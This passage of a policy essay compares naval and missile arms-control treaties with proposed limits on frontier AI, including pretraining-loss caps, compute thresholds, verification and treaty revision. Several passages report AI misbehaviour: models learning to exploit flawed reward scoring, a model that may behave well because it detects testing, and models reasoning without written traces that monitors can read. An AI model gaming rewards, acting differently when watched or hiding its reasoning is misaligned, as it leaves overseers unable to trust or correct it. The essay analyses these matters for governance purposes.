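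Companies can also move compute out of the training run that a rule counts. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's training. If a government capped new models but let companies keep their existing large ones, companies could use the old models as teachers, unless the rule counted or barred distillation.

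OpenAI's history provides a rough experiment. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress in those years came from reasoning and training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

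This growth was not diversion, because no rule capped pretraining in those years. It does show that developers could make rapid progress while pretraining barely changed. But OpenAI went back to improving its pretraining in 2026, so it apparently did not regard later training as a complete substitute. If reinforcement learning increased after some future cap, that would be weak evidence that the cap had caused the increase, because companies were already shifting toward it.

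### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a rule could instead use a measure of what the compute achieves, such as pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

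OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that later methods mainly put it to use. Loss measures this general ability in one number, which developers can check before they begin reinforcement learning. It keeps falling even after models reach top marks on ordinary tests, and it might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

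Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One condition for crossing them might be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, but does not know what they will be (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

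OpenAI is already close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the next models would enter the range two and a half months after the November model and leave it after about four months. Any limit meant to apply before then would have to be agreed very quickly.

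Companies would also have to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would look closer to a fixed limit than it was. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove much of this problem.

### What a loss limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own losses and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

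He first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compares each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 reproduces the figures from Anthropic's page.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
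| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so only loss figures from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. That capability gap is more than twice the one between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, both released in 2026. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

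These figures make a convincing case against a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, because he also asked for other measurements and listed advances outside pretraining among the problems to solve.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could, for example, change how it ends the pretraining run or train the model on goals besides predicting text, then use reinforcement learning to bring the model to the same final ability. Customers pay for what a finished model can do and never see its loss. A company could lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or lying to its evaluators.

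*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, which would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary research. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and this could also change its loss.

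### Reinforcement learning as the riskier route

The third objection is that limiting pretraining would divert effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects that companies would take smaller, cheaper models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

He thinks this route is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, and heavy training strengthens the habit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), another Chinese report on the exchange, says Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour.

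Kaplan also published automated audit results for four models that went through the same round of post-training. The results are ordered from the smallest model to the largest, and a lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, which fits his view that a stronger pretrained model learns more from the same safety training. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison is also weak because the four models differ in the strength of their pretraining, while the claim is about the effect of adding more reinforcement learning. A better test would give one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement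 learning and audit each version.

Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models used as monitors to improve too. He still thinks it is riskier to cap pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. In the earlier budget example, this amounts to a claim that the permitted activity is more dangerous per unit of effort than the restricted one. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement that shows whether he is right.

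### Combining several measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved in that research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. His plan also fits the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

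Anthropic has begun some of this measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

A limit on capability scores would cover gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and better methods, so it would leave developers fewer ways around it than a limit on compute or loss. Its main disadvantage is that developers can't measure what a finished model can do until it exists, whereas they can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. By then another country could steal the model, or the company could use it for research. The two kinds of measure are therefore more useful together than either is alone, though Kaplan gives a framework for tracking them and does not set a number at which companies must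 stop.

Larsen and his co-authors support a loss limit even in its simple form, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would gain some time and set a precedent that companies could extend to other kinds of training. But they suspect that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that does research better than any human. Such an AI could then help build still stronger models despite the limit.

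Larsen and colleagues are more worried about methods that companies discover but are not yet allowed to use. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep improving pretraining through theory and small experiments, and rivals might steal the results. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the company could apply all the saved methods at once and perhaps return close to the path it would have followed without a limit. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up a similar reserve. A rule that moves compute from research to customers leaves chips that a company can move back, and a waiting period leaves finished models ready for use.

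They propose limiting research into pretraining methods as well as large pretraining runs. The limit on research would probably be hard to enforce by restricting compute alone, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied could have been developed on eight chips.

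## What the naval, missile and AI cases share and where they differ

The naval treaties, the 1972 agreements and the proposals to bar superintelligence each restrict one part of a rivalry and leave other parts unrestricted. The table compares them on five questions. No government has adopted a ban on superintelligence, so the answers for AI are forecasts.

| | Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Agreements of 1972 | Proposed bars on superintelligence |
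|---|---|---|---|
| Could the parties define and count the limited thing? | Yes, by ship, weight and gun size | Yes, by silo, submarine tube and radar | Not directly; rules would count chips, compute or test scores |
| Was the permitted thing less dangerous? | Cruisers, yes; carriers, only at first | No, in the case of accurate MIRVs in silos | Yes for most everyday uses; doubtful for AI research and some military AI |
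| Could a party quickly turn permitted things into forbidden ones? | Light cruisers into heavy ones, but no cruiser into a battleship | Hardly; a MIRV cannot become a missile defence | Yes for chips; probably for methods and automated researchers |
| Did the parties foresee or want the diversion? | The United States tried to prevent it; Britain wanted freedom to build cruisers | American officials foresaw it, and some wanted it | Yes; most proposals rely on it |
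| Did revision come in time? | Partly; limits on cruiser numbers took eight years | No; a signed limit on total warheads took nineteen years | It might have to come within months |

### What each limit counted

Battleships and missile silos were easy to count because they were large, took years to build and had no civilian use. AI has none of these advantages. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that governments make a basic mistake when they treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, because it is a general-purpose capability in which countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a strong objection to limiting AI as a whole, but a weaker one to limiting large training runs, because chips are among the inputs the institute lists and governments can count them.

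AI also has no natural threshold at which to set a limit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously. A model just below a limit would be worth almost as much as one just above it. In this respect, AI is more like warships than nuclear weapons. A cruiser of 9,900 tons was hardly weaker than one of 10,100, so the negotiators of 1922 had to set the limit somewhat arbitrarily.

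Even an accurate count can measure the wrong thing. In his 1985 essay *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, the American economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of nuclear arms control, argued that the kind of weapons a treaty limits matters more than the number it allows. The earlier example of 100 missiles on each side supports him, because the result depended on how many warheads each missile carried.

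Kissinger had reached a similar view by 1983. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, he wrote that SALT II was flawed because it counted delivery vehicles just as warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate. He had defended the same kind of count to the Senate in 1972.

### Whether the permitted competition was safer

Cruisers were a milder form of competition than battleships, and carriers became a more dangerous one as aircraft improved. MIRVs on land-based missiles made a first strike more attractive within a few years. Permitted AI varies even more in how dangerous it is, because it includes both systems that read medical scans and systems that plan wars.

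*Superintelligence Strategy* warned that advanced AI might find hidden missiles or make missile defence work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation collection, he argues that an attacker could never test such a plan in real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements or other ways of delivering its weapons. He worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

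Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government may attack if it believes, even wrongly, that its rival is about to find all its submarines. The American dispute over the window of vulnerability makes this plausible. Military AI could therefore be a dangerous outlet for competition even if Fearon is right about the technology.

In the earlier cases, officials foresaw diversion but did not prevent it. Hughes tried in 1921 to limit the alternatives to battleships, and Smith warned about MIRVs in 1969, but other governments or officials wanted those weapons. The designers of AI limits plan for diversion, and several would push companies from research into serving customers. That makes sense only if serving customers does little to bring superintelligence closer.

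### When permitted work leads to the forbidden thing

Shipyards building cruisers did not produce a battleship by accident. Japan came closest with the Mogami conversions, but it had planned them from the start and got only heavy cruisers. Likewise, MIRVs did not bring either superpower closer to a national missile defence. In both cases, the money and skill that went into the permitted weapon were unavailable for the forbidden one.

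With AI, permitted work may supply what a banned superintelligence project needs. Chips and coding agents that serve customers can also be used for AI research, and methods that make an everyday model cheaper or more reliable will often improve a much stronger one.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to dominance in AI. They say most leading companies are planning for it. A company that improved its coding agents only to win customers could still end up with most of what a recursion requires.

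The size of this effect strongly influences how much a ban slows progress toward superintelligence. Suppose a country spends 60 units a year on work aimed directly at superintelligence and 40 on other AI, and each unit spent on other AI yields a quarter of the progress of a unit spent on direct work. Before a ban, the country makes 60 + (40 × 0.25) = 70 units of progress a year. If a ban stops the direct work and the whole 60 moves into permitted AI, the country makes 100 × 0.25 = 25 units a year, so progress that used to take one year takes 2.8.

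| Progress from permitted work, compared with direct work | Time to make one year's former progress if nothing moves | Time if all 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| A tenth | 16 years | 6.4 years |
| A quarter | 7 years | 2.8 years |
| A half | 4 years | 1.6 years |

For battleships and cruisers, the fraction was close to zero, so diversion could create a new danger but not undo the ban. If the fraction is a quarter, diversion cuts the delay from six extra years to less than two. Nobody has measured the fraction for AI. It would probably rise as AI takes over more research, because better AI products would then also be better at research.

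There is a good case that governments could still separate the most important work from everyday use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence.

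Research on already trained models is harder to see from outside a company. Thousands of automated researchers working on the next model would use the same chips in much the same way as thousands of agents working for banks. Auditors inside the company could still check who ordered the work and where the results went. The proposals to cap research compute depend on this kind of accounting.

The case for separation is convincing for the largest training runs and for research that fills whole data centres. It is weaker for new methods, many of which Barnett found need little compute, and for gains from longer reasoning, which Daley notes need no new training run. A limit on large-scale work would therefore probably delay superintelligence for as long as the final steps need a lot of compute, and nobody knows how long that will be.

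### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors would have to look inside data centres to separate permitted from forbidden work, and they would learn more than whether a state is complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem helps explain why arms control is rare. A state must show its rival enough to prove that it is keeping the agreement, but in a passage that Lamberth and Scharre quote, Coe and Vaynman warn that this transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" useful to the rival in an arms race or a war. For some weapons, one side needs more access to verify compliance than the other can safely give.

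Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in their chapter of the RAND collection. Outsiders can usually tell a warship from a merchant ship. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they occupy a few dedicated sites, and an inspector in a power station learns little about the country's army. Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart, and AI is present throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They believe that inspectors could not check a general AI model without seeing its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use, and that no government would accept this.

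One proposal is for leading states and companies to agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or safety procedures. This might slow a race in AI weapons, but it would do little about superintelligence, which a civilian company could build on unmarked commercial chips.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most useful reply to Coe and Vaynman. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A government that disclosed the locations of its data centres would give up no more than that. Devices built into the chips might then report how much training the chips had done without revealing the data or the model. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems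 of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame.

That preparation is a demanding condition, because nobody has yet shown that such devices can resist a determined government. Baker's argument fits limits on training compute, for which inspectors mainly need to count operations. The dead zone is a more serious problem for limits on research, because inspectors would have to understand what the researchers were doing.

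Without inspectors, rivals have to rely on spying. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a criticism of the plan for deterrence by sabotage, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spying would work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but watching them may reveal little about progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had made up for limited hardware. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and at many laboratories at once. Finally, a country that spies on a rival's progress can use the same methods to steal its work, which gives the rival a reason to hide more.

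Arnold fears that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China collecting advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence and that their plan would reduce them through agreed inspections and clear warnings. They are right about where the danger comes from, but this doesn't show that anyone could observe progress well enough to avoid such errors. Their better answer is to watch for a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI with no people involved. Such a fleet would need a lot of compute and, on their timetable, would run for months.

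Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects these problems to make one another worse. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size but may still carry it out. Like Coe and Vaynman, he warns that the evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. He also warns that better monitoring makes spying easier, because software that can find a hidden training run could also work out a laboratory's schedule from its chip failures, power use and hiring. His last warning is that instruments cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept, so opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat.

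The nuclear test ban is his example of the last problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or explosions, and the United States wanted seven. Because they could not agree, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify, and so both countries moved their testing underground.

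For AI, Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. He would slow the loop by designing monitoring that can reveal compliance and very little else, and by testing it jointly before negotiators fix their positions. Scientists spent two decades developing methods for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is far too long for AI.

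In Baker's history, every strong system of nuclear inspection grew out of a weaker one, which gives some reason for hope. An early system repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors much greater powers. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September might be a start, although Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

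### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of a few AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but they do so by releasing a product, and the harm comes later, when someone uses the model to attack a power grid or design a disease. Gibbons cites two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. She still finds the comparison helpful as a warning about giving so much responsibility to single individuals.

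Her objection matters for diversion because a treaty between governments would have to control companies that sell AI to the public. In 1972 neither Washington nor Moscow had to worry about private firms selling MIRVs. A limit on AI would need domestic laws and inspectors inside companies as well as promises between states.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon agree that the analogy is troubled but defend its use for verification. They point out that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes really are civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons. A bar on superintelligence would need both kinds, the first for companies that serve customers and the second for the governments that have signed. Panda and McKeon also expect politics to be a bigger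 obstacle than technology, as it was with nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that analogies can help with policy even when the technologies differ substantially. That seems right for diversion, which depends on how governments and companies respond to limits and hardly at all on whether AI resembles a bomb. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under a threshold, much as navies had done with cruisers. The analogy is least reliable for predicting what permitted work will lead to, because neither warships nor missiles helped to design their successors.

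### Designing a limit with diversion in mind

Counting launchers missed MIRVs, which is the best reason to limit a dangerous function as well as its proxy. An international ban on blinding lasers, which has worked so far, takes another approach. Lamberth and Scharre explain that it prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power.

For AI, the dangerous function might be research that runs without human control. A rule against such research would apply even if companies found a way to do it with less compute. But a company can misrepresent the purpose of its research more easily than the chips it uses, and companies value AI research more than armies ever valued blinding lasers. A treaty would still need a limit on compute or pretraining loss as an earlier check.

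Negotiators should also expect every party to build right up to any limit, as navies did with cruisers and the Soviet Union did with MIRVs. Before agreeing to a threshold for AI, governments should ask whether they could accept rivals owning as many models just below it as those rivals can afford. A threshold chosen to spare every existing product, as the cruiser limit spared the Hawkins class, will probably fail that test.

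Lamberth and Scharre note that a ban can be easier before armed forces rely on the weapon. American attempts to limit MIRVs in 1973 and 1974 came after that point. With AI, the time to act may be even shorter. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Daley notes that inspectors prevent nothing if they detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. Monitoring therefore has to work during training.

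Governments that limit AI early, before they understand it, will get some things wrong, as the negotiators of 1922 did with aircraft carriers.

Inspectors also need to monitor permitted weapons and facilities. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors therefore kept watch outside the factory that assembled the SS-25. START went further by stationing inspectors at some sites around the clock and letting them examine every vehicle large enough to carry a limited item, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The equivalent for AI would be permanent monitoring of data centres that officially only serve customers.

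Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. One of the worst failures came under such an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention until defectors revealed the programme, according to Wasil and colleagues. In both biology and AI, the same equipment has legal and illegal uses, so a treaty without inspections is a poor model for a ban on superintelligence.

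The parties should also fix the dates for revision in advance. The Washington treaty called for a conference on technical changes after about eight years. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they would reduce it more than 1.6 million-fold in eight years, and a fixed compute limit would restrict almost nothing by then. The ABM Treaty's commission is a better precedent because it met at least twice a year. The compute needed would fall about 2.4-fold between meetings six months apart, and the commission could lower the limit to match.

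### Relaxing or ending a limit on AI

Revising an agreement could also mean loosening its limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how governments would decide that a cap on training compute had achieved its purpose. Finke examines eight cases, including the Washington and ABM treaties, and finds that none of the agreements set conditions for ending it once it had succeeded. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied party can leave.

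Finke considers several tests for raising the cap. Governments could wait until experts agree that AI is safe, but they might not trust the experts or might weigh the risks differently. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would provide little evidence about the stronger models that the cap had prevented. Companies would also work hard to satisfy whatever test the treaty set, whether or not this made AI safer, just as shipbuilders built ships up to the limits of each category.

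Nobody can yet write a good test, so Finke would postpone it. The cap would take effect at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it end. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

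The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but its end date creates a risk. A government that wanted to be free of the cap could refuse every condition and every extension. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting a limit to expire would prepare for that day. Japan did this with the turrets of its Mogami-class cruisers, and AI companies could do it by saving up better training methods. The temptation would be weaker if the cap were extended automatically unless most parties objected, though fewer governments might sign.

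The four months' notice is based on how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. Finke mainly worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly buy enough chips to catch up, and the members would need time to respond. If no outsider could catch up that way, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A notice period would give less protection under an AI agreement than under the naval and ABM treaties. A country that left one of those treaties still needed years to build a battleship or a missile defence, which gave the other parties further warning. A country that left an AI agreement would already have its permitted data centres and could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. The other members could do the same, so the four-month notice period would mostly be time for a last attempt at negotiation.
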